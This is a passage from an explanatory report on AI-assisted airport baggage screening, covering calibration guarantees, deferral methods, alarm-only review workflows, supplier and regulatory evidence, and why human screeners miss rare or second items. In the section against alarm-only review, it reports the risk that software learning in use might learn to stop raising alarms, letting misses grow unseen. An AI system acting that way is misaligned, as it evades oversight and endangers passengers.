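Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration images and the next image are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This assumption fails if the operator calibrates in summer and passengers later pack heavy coats, or if the airport replaces the scanner. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known change by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. An operator who doesn't know how the bags have changed has to collect new images and calibrate again.

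The guarantee also does not cover new types of hazard. If the calibration set contained only metal knives, a 2% target is not guaranteed to hold for ceramic ones.

Deliberate concealment is harder still, because people who hide a knife may choose the place where the system is most likely to miss it. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a worst-case version for inputs that someone may have manipulated. For baggage, the operator could scan each knife in five hiding places and count a miss if the system clears any of the scans. The threshold would then allow for people who pick the best of those five places, but not for people who use a place that wasn't tested.

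A system can also meet the target on average while missing every hazard in a small group of images. Suppose 19 of the 999 calibration images show a knife beside a hat. The system could miss all 19, find every other hazard, and still meet the 2% target. The operator can prevent this by calibrating separately on knives beside hats and using the lower of the two thresholds. The separate calibration would need at least 49 images, which the matched pairs described earlier could supply.

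### Other signals for referral

Researchers have proposed many other signals that a model's answer may be wrong. A screening system can use these signals to refer images that the cost rule would clear, but should never use them to clear images that the rule would refer. An unreliable signal then causes unnecessary work but no additional misses.

**Distance from typical outputs.** Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, use all the softmax scores instead of only the highest. They find the centre of each class by averaging the outputs for its correctly classified images, then measure how far a new output lies from that centre. The threshold is the smallest distance they found for any wrong answer. On handwritten digits and small photographs, only 0.04% of correct answers lay beyond it.

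This separation looks almost too good. Some wrong answers are recorded as 1.40 from the centre, but with ten classes an output can't be much more than 0.95 from the centre of the class it favours. The distances for wrong answers must therefore be measured from the centre of the correct class, and nobody knows the correct class when the system is in use. A wrong answer gives the correct class at most half of the total score, so it must be at least about 0.7 from that class's centre. The clear separation follows from this geometry, so it isn't evidence that the method can recognise a confident mistake.

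Scores of 0.12 for the knife and 0.88 for the hat are only about 0.17 from a typical "hat" output. With a threshold of about 0.7, the system would accept "hat".

RISAN, a network designed by Kalra and colleagues, learns to classify images while also learning when to abstain. One output is a score that gives the class, and another sets how close to zero that score must be for the network to abstain. This threshold can vary between images. Developers set the penalty for abstaining, and the network rarely abstains when the classes are easy to separate. SelectiveNet, an earlier design, instead aims to classify a fixed share of images, which makes the amount of review easier to plan but can lead to unnecessary referrals.

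When Kalra and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels, RISAN was at least 6 to 7% more accurate than the alternatives while abstaining on few images. This result is relevant to baggage collections such as SIXray, in which many hazard images were wrongly labelled harmless. However, the experiment spread its errors evenly over both classes rather than mislabelling only hazard images.

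The researchers also tested a picture of an animal with a dog's head and body and a cat's legs and tail. An ordinary network classified it as a dog, while RISAN abstained. This result is encouraging for images with evidence of two classes, but it comes from a single picture. RISAN also handles only two classes, and it has the same weakness as Chow's rule because it penalizes both kinds of error equally.

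Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor to predict when the detector YOLOv8 has missed someone. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal representation of an image with that of DINO, a general image model, and rejects the image if the two differ too much.

Without the monitor, the detector missed 35.7% of the people in 2,693 COCO photographs. With the monitor set to a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted.

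Three methods that measure only an image's unfamiliarity raised the figure to no more than 65.5%. A photograph in which the detector misses somebody can look ordinary, and so can a scan of a bag with a knife in it. Training on the detector's actual misses seems to account for the larger improvement.

The monitor did much worse on cartoons, sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar images. On average, the detector found 34.2% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 29.1% without the monitor. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results contradict this. A similar monitor for baggage would need many examples of knives that the detector had missed, and new ones whenever the scanner or the detector changed. It would also take more computing time, because two large models would have to process each image.

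**Correcting the most harmful errors.** *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) describes a method that changes the classifier's answer when it predicts a serious error. One small model uses the classifier's scores to predict whether the answer is wrong. If so, a second predicts whether the error is serious, such as confusing a benign skin lesion with a malignant one. If the second model predicts that a "benign" answer is a serious error, the program switches to the most probable malignant class, and vice versa.

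In a test on 1,512 images of skin lesions, the number of serious errors fell from 220 to 145, a reduction of 34.1%. But all of the improvement was in false alarms:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: benign called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin: malignant called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Prostate: benign called malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate: malignant called benign | 136 | 115 |

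The program missed three more malignant skin lesions than before, though it missed 21 fewer cancers in prostate images. A buyer who saw only the 34.1% figure would think the skin system had become safer for patients with cancer. In screening, the program should be allowed to change "harmless" to "hazard" but not the reverse, so that it could add false alarms but no misses.

### Learning to defer

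The cost rule uses one value of h for all images, although a reviewer may be good at finding guns and poor at finding disassembled explosives. Learning to defer accounts for such differences. Developers train the system on images labelled with their true contents and a person's decision. The system learns to hand over images on which the person is likely to do better than the model.

In the cost rule, h then depends on the image. Suppose two images both have a hazard probability of 0.0002. If reviewers catch 90% of the hazards in images like the first, the threshold for review is 0.00011, so the system refers it. If they catch only 30% in images like the second, the threshold is 0.00033, so the system doesn't refer it. But clearing the second image would be a poor response if a hand search or an explosives swab could find what the reviewer would miss.

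Airports already have some suitable training data, because threat image projection inserts images of hazards into scans and records how screeners respond. The data go out of date when screeners gain experience, grow tired or start to rely on the machine. A system trained on old data may therefore refer the wrong images to them.

The system also has to recognise when it needs help, which is difficult even in simple settings. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with a video game in which a program must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the program hand control to a mentor who knew the goal.

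The two best methods were simple. In one, the program asked for help when its top probability for its next move was low. In the other, it asked at random moments, so the longer it went without finding the coin, the more likely it was to have asked. Some more elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than choosing at random which games to hand over. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best, and suggests that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than those methods were designed to detect. A small knife in an otherwise ordinary bag may be just as hard to detect.

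Sometimes the model lacks information about what its developers wanted, and one answer from a person can settle many images. Researchers in AI alignment, which is about making AI systems do what people intend, have built a benchmark for this problem. In its labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". A classifier could fit the labels by using either the facial expressions or the words. Given a smiling face marked "SAD", it should work out both possible rules and ask a person which one the developers intended.

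The same choice could arise in training a screening model. If every training image with a hat was harmless and every image without one contained a knife, "flag knives" and "flag anything without a hat" would fit the labels equally well. The two rules would disagree on an image of a knife beside a hat. Ordinary training produces only one of the rules, possibly the wrong one, and doesn't reveal that another would fit. To find both, the methods tested on the benchmark also need unlabelled images on which the rules disagree. At least one of these methods works best when such images make up about half of the unlabelled set, so a developer would probably have to pack and scan bags containing both knives and hats on purpose.

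## Choosing which images a person reviews

After the machine sorts the images, the operator must decide which ones people review and whether those reviewers may overrule the machine. In the example below, the same machine and reviewers find from 72 to 98 of 100 knives, depending on how the operator combines the machine's work with theirs.

### The same million bags under five workflows

The table uses the earlier example of a million bags, 100 of which hold a hazard, and assumes that every hazard is a knife. The machine detects 90% of the knives and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless bags. People detect 80% of the knives on screen and flag an assumed 3% of the harmless bags. The table also assumes that people's errors are independent of the machine's and that a hand search finds every knife.

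| Workflow | Images viewed | Bags opened | Knives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People view every image without a machine | 1,000,000 | 30,100 | 80 |
| People view every image, and either they or the machine can stop a bag | 1,000,000 | 78,600 | 98 |
| People view only the alarms and can dismiss them | 50,100 | 1,600 | 72 |
| Staff open every bag that raises an alarm | 0 | 50,100 | 90 |
| People view the alarms and a random 10% of the cleared images | 145,100 | 4,400 | 73 |

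Of 100 knives, the machine finds 90. If either the machine or a person can stop a bag, people find eight of the ten it missed, for a total of 98. If people review on screen only the images the machine flags, they dismiss 18 of the 90 knives as false alarms. That leaves 72, fewer than people find without a machine.

Opening every bag that raises an alarm finds those 18 knives but takes about 48,500 more bag searches, or 2,700 per knife. Having people also view the 950,000 cleared images finds another eight knives, each of which takes about 119,000 image views and 3,600 bag searches. An operator with limited staff should therefore start by opening more of the bags that raised an alarm.

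A middle course is to let the reviewer dismiss an alarm only after identifying the harmless object that caused it. If reviewers dismiss 80% of the false alarms this way, and wrongly dismiss 5% of the knives, staff open about 10,100 bags and find 85 or 86 knives.

Under the European Commission's 2023 regulation, a screener has to resolve an APIDS alarm to their own satisfaction, which could include dismissing it on screen. For an explosives alarm, however, staff have to screen the bag again by an additional method. The only exception is for explosive detection systems that the airport installed before 1 July 2023 and uses without APIDS software.

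### When the machine only advises

At many checkpoints, a screener sees every image with the machine's marks on it and makes the final decision. The number of knives found then depends on how often screeners accept the machine's marks on the 18 knives they would otherwise miss. Screeners find 98 knives in total if they accept all of these marks, 89 if they accept half, and 80 if they accept none. Opening every bag that raises an alarm finds more knives than this if screeners reject more than about 44% of these marks.

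They may well reject that many when the images are difficult. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) found in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that screeners ignored many explosives alarms when the bags contained electronic devices, and missed many bombs as a result. The researchers recommend that an explosives alarm always lead to a further search, such as opening the bag or testing it for traces of explosives.

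### Difficulties that people and machines share

The figure of 98 knives depends on the errors being independent, which is unlikely, because a knife under a laptop is hard for both people and machines to see. Suppose 80 of the knives are clearly visible and 20 lie under laptops:

| Position of the knives | Number | Machine finds | People find | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
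| Clearly visible | 80 | 78 | 72 | 70.2 | 0.2 |
| Under a laptop | 20 | 12 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 80 | 75 | 5 |

The machine still finds 90 knives, people find 80, and their errors are independent within each row. But together they now find only 95, so human review adds five knives instead of eight. In the worst case, people miss all ten knives that the machine missed, and viewing 950,000 cleared images finds no more knives.

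Alarm-only review on screen improves slightly, from 72 knives found to 75, because the knives the machine finds tend to be ones people can also recognise. It still finds fewer than people working alone.

A second check helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. A laptop that hides an object from the machine in a flat image also hides it from a person viewing the same image, but a reviewer who can rotate a CT image or open the bag can look around or behind the laptop.

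### The knife and the hat

A screener could probably see the knife beside the hat, because a hat barely weakens an X-ray beam, but a single-label classifier may still label the image "hat" every time.

If all 100 knives lie beside hats and the classifier clears every one of those images, alarm-only review finds no knives, because nobody sees the cleared images. Training the reviewers better or opening every bag that raises an alarm wouldn't change that. If people view all the cleared images, they find 80 of the knives, and if they view a random tenth, they find about eight.

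The same reasoning applies to anything an APIDS detector regularly overlooks, such as a type of knife that was missing from its training images.

### Uncertain images and random checks

An operator who can't have people view all 950,000 cleared images could have them view a tenth, about 95,000. The operator could choose the images with the highest hazard scores below the alarm threshold, in line with the rules for uncertain images, or take a random sample.

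Reviewing the highest-scoring images usually finds more knives than reviewing a random tenth of the images. If the highest-scoring images include six of the ten knives that the machine missed, people find about five of those six. A random tenth contains one of the missed knives on average, and people find it four times out of five. However, the random sample can also include confident errors. If the machine gives a very low knife score to a picture of a knife beside a hat, that picture won't be among the highest-scoring images, but it has a one in ten chance of being in the sample.

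Random checks can also reveal faults in the machine, though they reveal large failures much sooner than small ones. When the machine is working as expected, there is a 43% chance that viewing a random tenth of the cleared images will turn up no knives. Staff would have to view about 307,000 cleared images for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the machine could not recognise any of the 100 knives, it would clear about 95 of them. The same random tenth would then turn up seven or eight, giving the operator good reason to stop relying on the machine.

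Finding no missed hazards is therefore weak evidence that the machine misses none. The evidence is even weaker when people and the machine find the same images difficult. In the example with laptops, people would recognise only about half of the knives the machine missed, so checking images alone would make the machine's miss rate look about half its true value. The operator can avoid this by having staff open some of the sampled bags.

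### Two workflows on real airport images

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compared two of these workflows on 33,819 images from checkpoints at a hub airport. More than 100 inspectors had already decided whether to clear or reject the bags. The researchers ran a detector on the same images, then combined its decisions with the inspectors' decisions. After an expert reviewed the decisions, they counted 8,627 bags that should have been rejected.

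| Workflow | Images viewed | Bags rejected | Share of prohibited bags found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 33,819 | 9,011 | 90.3% |
| Detector alone | 0 | 13,240 | 96.1% |
| Detector's alarms stand, and inspectors view the cleared images | 20,579 | 14,324 | 100% |
| Inspectors view only the alarms and can dismiss them | 13,240 | 7,927 | 86.3% |

The last row differs from the published result, which gives 8,767 rejected bags and a detection rate of 96.1% for alarm-only review. The published rate includes 840 prohibited bags that the detector flagged but the inspectors cleared. Under the workflow's rule, an inspector's decision to clear a bag is final, so these 840 count as misses. That leaves 7,448 prohibited bags that both the detector and the inspectors rejected, a detection rate of 86.3%. As in the invented example, alarm-only review finds fewer prohibited bags than people do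 alone.

The 100% in the third row is also doubtful. It is correct only if no prohibited bag got past both the inspectors and the detector, and the researchers counted no such bags. The inspectors alone caught 339 prohibited bags, the detector alone caught 840, and both caught 7,448. If their errors were independent, about 339 × 840 / 7,448, or 38, bags should have escaped both, and the detection rate would be about 99.6%. If the same bags tended to be difficult for both, the rate would be lower still.

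The inspectors in this comparison never saw the detector's marks. If they had seen a box around each item, they might have recognised some of the 840 they had cleared, so 86.3% could be too low for a real checkpoint.

The result is probably much worse for knives. Power banks accounted for 82% of the inspectors' rejections, while a group of rare items that included knives made up 1.6%. All the detector's alarms were for power banks, cosmetics, liquids, lighters and lithium batteries. Under alarm-only review, a bag with a knife would have reached an inspector only if something in it had triggered one of those alarms. A buyer who saw only the overall detection rate would not notice this gap.

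### What suppliers reported in 2023

It is hard to tell how close commercial products come to 90% detection and 5% false alarms. The *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) by CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, covers ten suppliers of APIDS software. Those that disclosed figures reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all types of item, with slightly higher rates for guns than for knives. Their reported false alarm rates ranged from almost 0% to 10% and averaged less than 5%.

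In the published answers, Nuctech reported detecting 85% to 98% of all objects, and Rapiscan at least 90% of guns and 80% of knives. Smiths Detection called its detection rate "high" and at least comparable to that of human operators. The other seven suppliers gave no public detection rate. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the suppliers didn't test on a common set of items.

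The least favourable reading of Rapiscan's answers is 80% detection and 10% false alarms. At those rates, people who reviewed on screen only the images that raised an alarm would find 64 of the 100 knives and view about 100,000 images. Rapiscan gave these answers in an earlier survey, in 2021, so its current software may well be better.

Suppliers repeatedly told CASRA that heavy overlap can reduce detection. Many products therefore raise a "dark alarm" when part of the image is too dense to see through. This is useful under alarm-only review, because a knife hidden by a dense object can still lead to a search when the software can't recognise it. But dense, harmless objects also cause alarms. Long, pointed metal supports in the bag itself can set off false alarms too, because they look like knives.

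Most of the suppliers whose software was already in use said that staff either resolved alarms on screen or sent the bag to a recheck station. In the invented example, this choice changes the number of knives found by up to 18, so the software's detection rate alone is not enough to predict how many knives a checkpoint will find.

### Frankfurt and the European evaluations

In January 2026, the airport operator Fraport began regular use of the software APIDS at Frankfurt Airport. Passenger Terminal Today reported that it runs on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals and that security staff make the final decisions on the items it detects. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* says the software helps staff evaluate X-ray images. The software seems to advise screeners rather than limit them to images that trigger an alarm, though neither account specifies whether staff still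 view every image.

At Amsterdam's airport, people keep a larger role. According to Schiphol's *How do we check your suitcase?*, staff check hand baggage and an algorithm also examines it. A government-commissioned laboratory tests how well such algorithms detect prohibited items, and the airport tests how often they raise false alarms.

ECAC lists SeeTrue's APIDS software from 7 January 2026 and Smiths Detection's from 10 April, both at Standard 1, the lowest of three levels. Smiths Detection calls its test result a certification for "true alarm-only viewing". SeeTrue (2026) reports that throughput rose immediately at airports already using its software this way, but gives no figures.

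ECAC tests equipment in a laboratory against European performance standards, but each country's authority remains responsible for approving or certifying it, according to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*. Equipment that passes automatically becomes eligible for the European Union's own approval mark. The result applies only to the tested configuration, which for these two products includes the scanner model, the software version and the types of tray.

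National authorities can also set requirements beyond ECAC's, so an airport can't assume that software on the ECAC list will satisfy its own regulator. The Dutch authority tested the Smiths Detection software against additional national requirements (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*), and Smiths Detection describes similar additional tests in Germany.

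The term "alarm-only" may be misleading, because alarms can include bags that the system would otherwise clear. Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, written before these approvals, explains that the standards require the system to select some of these bags as random alarms. Standard 3 combines alarm-only viewing with 10% random alarms, and the required share falls as the standard rises. The share at Standard 1 should therefore be above 10%, unless the scheme has since changed.

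These random alarms could account for most of the work. In the invented example, a random tenth of the cleared images adds 95,000 images to the 50,000 real alarms. An airport calculating how many fewer staff it might need should ask its national authority what the current percentage is and whether staff have to open the selected bags or only view the images.

### The case for alarm-only review

The main argument for alarm-only review is that it reduces workload. At ten seconds an image, viewing a million images takes about 2,800 hours, while viewing only the 50,100 that raise alarms takes 139. An airport that is short of screeners could keep more lanes open, or give each alarm a full minute and still need only 835 hours. Alarm-only review also shortens queues if the scanner no longer has to wait for a person to look at each bag.

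The saving is smaller when explosives alarms are included. Huegli and colleagues give false alarm rates of 6% to 20% for a common type of explosives detection that uses several X-ray views. If the false alarm rate for knives is 5% and the errors are independent, 11% to 24% of harmless bags would raise an alarm. Newer CT scanners may do better, but an airport should base its staffing on all alarms together.

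Reviewers might also pay closer attention if they saw hazards more often. In the example, one in 10,000 bags holds a knife, compared with about one in 560 bags that raise an alarm. The difference would be smaller at real checkpoints, because airports already add artificial hazards. Huegli and colleagues put the resulting prevalence at 2% to 4%.

Even very attentive reviewers can't make up for the machine's misses. If extra time raised their detection rate on alarms from 80% to 95%, they would find 85 or 86 knives instead of 72, but they could never find more than the 90 the machine flagged.

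Smiths Detection adds that algorithms don't tire, are impartial and reduce the threat from insiders. These are advantages over a human screener, who can have a bad day or take a bribe. But the company is wrong to claim that algorithms do not "make mistakes". It had told CASRA that its own software raised false alarms on up to 10% of harmless items.

The company also points to hold baggage, where alarm-only review has been used for years. An account from the National Academies Press describes a similar arrangement in the United States, in which the software directs an officer to a suspicious item and the officer tries to resolve the alarm on screen. This precedent shows that the workflow is practical on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence for finding knives. The hold systems look for explosives, which they recognise by material, while APIDS also has to recognise objects by shape. Missing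 a knife also matters less in hold baggage, because passengers can't reach it during the flight.

### The case against it

Because software is consistent, someone who finds a way past it may be able to use the same method repeatedly. Suppose the software always misses a knife packed in a certain way. Under alarm-only review without random checks, a knife packed that way would get through every time. If people who detect 80% of such knives also viewed the images, the chance of getting through three times in a row would be 0.8%.

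Alarm-only review also keeps the people who maintain the software from learning what it misses. Staff see each false alarm and can report it, but they never see an image of a missed knife. Most suppliers told CASRA that they use feedback from airports to improve their products, and one also adjusts its thresholds. If nearly all the feedback concerns false alarms, there will be pressure to raise the thresholds, and the software will miss more knives without anyone at the checkpoint noticing. CASRA describes a related risk for software that learns while in use, which might learn not to raise alarms because almost all bags are harmless. None of the suppliers allowed this kind of learning. Random checks and test bags with known contents would provide some of the missing feedback.

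Some explosive detection systems work properly only if passengers take large electronics or liquids out of their bags. A screener who views every image can spot a forgotten laptop, but if screeners view only images for which the system raises an alarm, the airport needs software or another procedure to catch such items. The most advanced CT scanners avoid this problem.

Having people review only the images that raise an alarm, and letting them dismiss alarms on screen, is hard to justify for knives unless the machine is clearly better than the people it replaces and the reviewers rarely dismiss a real hazard. In the example, even a perfect machine would leave the checkpoint with 80 knives, the same as people alone, if reviewers still dismissed one real alarm in five. An airport that can't have people view every image should open each bag that raises an alarm unless the reviewer can identify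 the harmless object that caused it. It should use part of the time it saves to review the highest-scoring cleared images and a random sample of the rest.

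## How reviewers miss second items and rare items

The workflows in the previous section are based on people finding 80 of 100 knives on screen, but that share varies in practice. People who search without machine advice miss more knives when other objects crowd the image, when they have already found something else, and when knives are rare.

### A hat, a bottle and a knife

A subsequent search miss occurs when a screener finds one target in a bag and then overlooks another. For example, a screener might find a large bottle of water, which is a target because airports restrict liquids in cabin baggage, and then overlook a knife. If the bag held a knife and a hat instead, overlooking the knife would be an ordinary miss in clutter, because screeners are not asked to look for hats. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, trace the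 idea to radiologists in the 1960s and report that such misses can account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

How much a harmless item interferes with detecting a threat in the same bag depends on the item. Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013), in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, tested 80 certified screeners on 96 bags. The detection rates are confidential, but screeners who saw the bags with laptops inside detected substantially fewer threats than those who saw the laptops separately. Showing five views from slightly different angles helped a little but did not make up for leaving the laptop in. A hat should reduce detection much less in an X-ray image.

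A harmless object that stands out can also make people stop looking too soon. *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target* found that this effect disappears when the object resembles the target, as a metal hairpin resembles a folding knife. A hat is unlikely to have this effect in an X-ray image, where it is faint, but a bright hat in a camera frame might, because it can stand out and doesn't resemble a knife.

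At a checkpoint, finding either of two items is enough to have the bag opened, so a subsequent search miss (overlooking a second item after finding the first) does harm only if the hand search stops at the first item. In an invented example, 100 bags each contain a bottle and a knife, and the screener finds the bottle in 90 of them. Finding the bottle lowers the detection rate for the knife from 80% to 60%, so the screener misses 36 knives in those 90 bags and two in the other ten.

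If officers search every rejected bag completely and find everything in it, only the two knives in the cleared bags get through. If they take out the bottle and close the bag whenever the screener has reported nothing else, 38 knives get through. With a complete search, the bottle makes the knife easier to catch, because the screener would have missed 20 of the 100 knives if there had been no bottles.

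### Why a first find can lead to a second miss

The oldest explanation is that people are satisfied once they find something and stop looking, but the evidence is mixed. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. If they had stopped at the first abnormality, they should have finished sooner. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that people rarely stopped searching straight after the first find. A later study found shorter search times when there were several abnormalities, but its radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of the images.

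Differences between people support the theory better. People who searched for less time after finding the first target missed more second targets, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's score on a separate test of sustained attention. People who expected a second target also tended to search longer. So stopping early probably causes some of these misses, but not most.

Another theory is that finding one target prepares people to notice similar targets and makes them more likely to overlook different ones. Researchers tested this in a simulated baggage task with close to 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when the two had the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed fewest when the two were identical, such as two pistols. Some subsequent search misses remained even when the targets were identical, so similarity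 cannot be the whole explanation. If the theory is right, a screener who has found a bottle is more likely to overlook a knife than another bottle.

The third theory is that the first target uses up attention and working memory, leaving less for the rest of the search. Adamo and colleagues describe several experiments that support it:

- People missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the display after they had found it.
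- They were more likely to miss a second target if they looked at it about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after the first. Psychologists call this brief lapse an attentional blink.
- Other items close to the second target made it harder to find, but items close to a single target did not have this effect.

The last result seems to conflict with the laptop study, where clutter impaired the search for a single threat, but the items in the experiment were near the target, whereas a laptop can cover it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find fewer targets as objects overlap more, and that showing them at separate depths helps. These findings are another argument for CT images.

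Adamo and colleagues combine the three theories. They suggest that people keep the first target in mind as a model of what to look for, which uses up working memory and favours similar objects until the model fades. They call this proposal largely untested. At a checkpoint, the theories imply different responses after a screener finds an item. Telling screeners to keep searching would address early stopping, but taking the item out and scanning the bag again would also remove the object that occupies their attention.

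### How researchers measure the effect, and why they disagree

Radiology researchers usually compare two versions of the same X-ray, one with an extra abnormality added. If radiologists find the original abnormality less often in that version, the extra one has impaired the search. The matched pairs of bags described earlier use the same method. It counts misses even when the radiologist did not find the added abnormality first, so the mere presence of that abnormality may have caused some of them.

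Psychologists began with simpler displays, in which people looked for a T among shapes like an L. They compared how often people found a pale T when it was alone and when there was also a dark T. Later experiments counted only the displays in which people had found the dark T first. This exaggerates the effect, though it seems sensible because a subsequent search miss has to follow a find.

Suppose people search 100 images that each contain a gun and a knife. They find the gun in 90 and the knife in 80, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. They therefore find both in 72 images, only the gun in 18, only the knife in eight, and neither in two. They find the gun first in 54 of the 72 images where they find both.

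The researcher now keeps only the images in which people found the gun first or found only the gun. There are 54 + 18 = 72 of these, and people found the knife in 54, or 75%. This is five percentage points below 80% only because the researcher discarded the images in which the knife was easiest to find.

A correction by Becker and colleagues, which Adamo and colleagues recommend, calculates the rate to expect if the two finds are independent. In simplified form, it is:

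expected rate = a × s / (a × s + 1 − a)

Here a is the share of two-target images in which people find the knife, and s is the share in which they find the knife second, among the images in which they find both objects. With a = 0.8 and s = 54/72 = 0.75, the expected rate is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. Only a rate below 75% would be evidence of a subsequent search miss.

Adamo and colleagues list the results of four methods applied to the same data. The effect size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, so a larger number means a bigger difference relative to the variation between people.

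| Comparison for the pale T | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Alone, against displays in which people also found the dark T | 0.93 |
| Alone, against displays in which people found the dark T first | 1.63 |
| The same, with matched displays | 1.50 |
| Expected rate, against displays in which people found the dark T first | 0.95 |

The effect was statistically significant with every method, but its estimated size varied by a factor of almost two. None of these numbers can be converted directly into extra misses at a checkpoint.

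Subsequent search misses do not appear in every experiment. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* describes two experiments without them, including one with the standard set-up. The targets in that experiment were categories of object instead of specific shapes, and screeners also search for categories, such as "any knife". The misses did occur with many kinds of target in the simulated baggage task, so the effect probably occurs with baggage, but its size there is uncertain.

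### Why people miss rare hazards

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if there is only one in the image. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

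Reviewers seem to miss rare items mainly because they become more reluctant to flag anything, rather than because they lose skill. Suppose a screener flags 90% of bags with a knife and 5% of harmless bags. If the screener becomes more reluctant to flag bags but no less skilled, both rates fall, possibly to about 68% and 0.7% in the simplest version of signal detection theory. Among a million bags with 100 knives, the screener would then miss about 32 knives instead of 10, and flag about 7,000 harmless bags instead of 50,000. Managers may welcome the shorter queue without noticing the extra misses.

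*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of 40% to 60%. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not change reliably.

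There is stronger evidence that the shift exists than there is for its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the studies did not report enough data for the rest.

Trained screeners show the effect too. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professionals took a one-hour test twice. Half of the images in one version contained a gun, knife or bomb, compared with an eighth in the other. When hazards were rarer, the screeners flagged a smaller share of both the hazards and the harmless bags. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of this shift.

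The screeners in Buser's experiment knew in advance how common the hazards would be, but they still needed about 20 minutes of experience to adjust fully. Telling screeners to expect more hazards is therefore unlikely to be enough. The effect could be larger at a real checkpoint, where hazards are much rarer than one in eight, because Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when prevalence differed more.

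In the combined studies, the shift was larger when people got feedback after every image on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that a harmless image was harmless, which reinforces the habit of clearing images. Real screeners seldom get such feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate the problem at airports.

How often each kind of hazard appears also affects whether reviewers find it. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches in the smartphone app Airport Scanner and found that people were very poor at detecting items that almost never appeared. A screener who often finds bottles may therefore still miss a knife if knives are rare.

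*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* suggests that also searching for other prohibited items partly offsets the low prevalence of weapons. An experiment that Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* casts doubt on this. Adding a water bottle as a target in 44% of the images did not reduce misses of a gun that appeared in 1%. Frequent targets did reduce misses when they belonged to the same category as the rare target, such as tools.

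### Looking at a knife without recognising it

Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. If a screener misses a knife, the record can show whether the screener's eyes ever rested on it. If they did, the screener may have looked too briefly to recognise the knife, or may have considered it and decided it was harmless.

In one chest X-ray study that Adamo and colleagues describe, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In the simpler letter displays, people had looked at only about half of the second targets they missed. The difference may arise because a lung abnormality can resemble healthy tissue, whereas a T is easy to recognise once somebody looks at it. Radiologists also know where in the body to look, but bags have no such regular layout. Screeners could therefore miss some items because they never look at them, and others because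 they look but don't recognise them.

According to the review of screeners' eye movements, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, take longer to look at a target, and are less likely to recognise it once they do. A screener typically spends only about six seconds on an image, so a delay in reaching a target leaves little time to look again.

Failing to recognise an object is harder to distinguish from misjudging it. Researchers often separate the two by a fixed viewing time, although some objects take longer to recognise than others. When radiologists in one study described their search aloud, fewer of their misses were conscious misjudgements than the viewing times had suggested. They also made fewer subsequent search misses, perhaps because speaking made their search more deliberate.

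### Searching the whole bag after any find

The best precaution against a subsequent search miss is to search the whole bag whenever anybody finds something in it. An officer who stops after finding the bottle hasn't completed a hand search as European rules define it. This advice is based on how checkpoints work, since none of the experiments above tested hand searches.

Experimental evidence supports removing the item and scanning the bag again. In *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, Cain, Biggs and colleagues split a search for several targets into separate searches. The search ended when a person found the first target, and the same display came back later without it. According to Adamo and colleagues, people then found the remaining target as often as they found a target that had been alone from the start. An airport could do the same by taking out the bottle and sending the bag through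 the scanner again. The screener would still miss some knives, so a new scan should not replace the hand search.

Other remedies have worked less well. Adamo and colleagues report disappointing results for checklists in radiology. Contrast dyes, which make some areas of a medical image stand out, increased subsequent search misses, possibly because they drew attention away from other areas. Marks from a machine can have a similar effect, as the next section explains.

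### A second search

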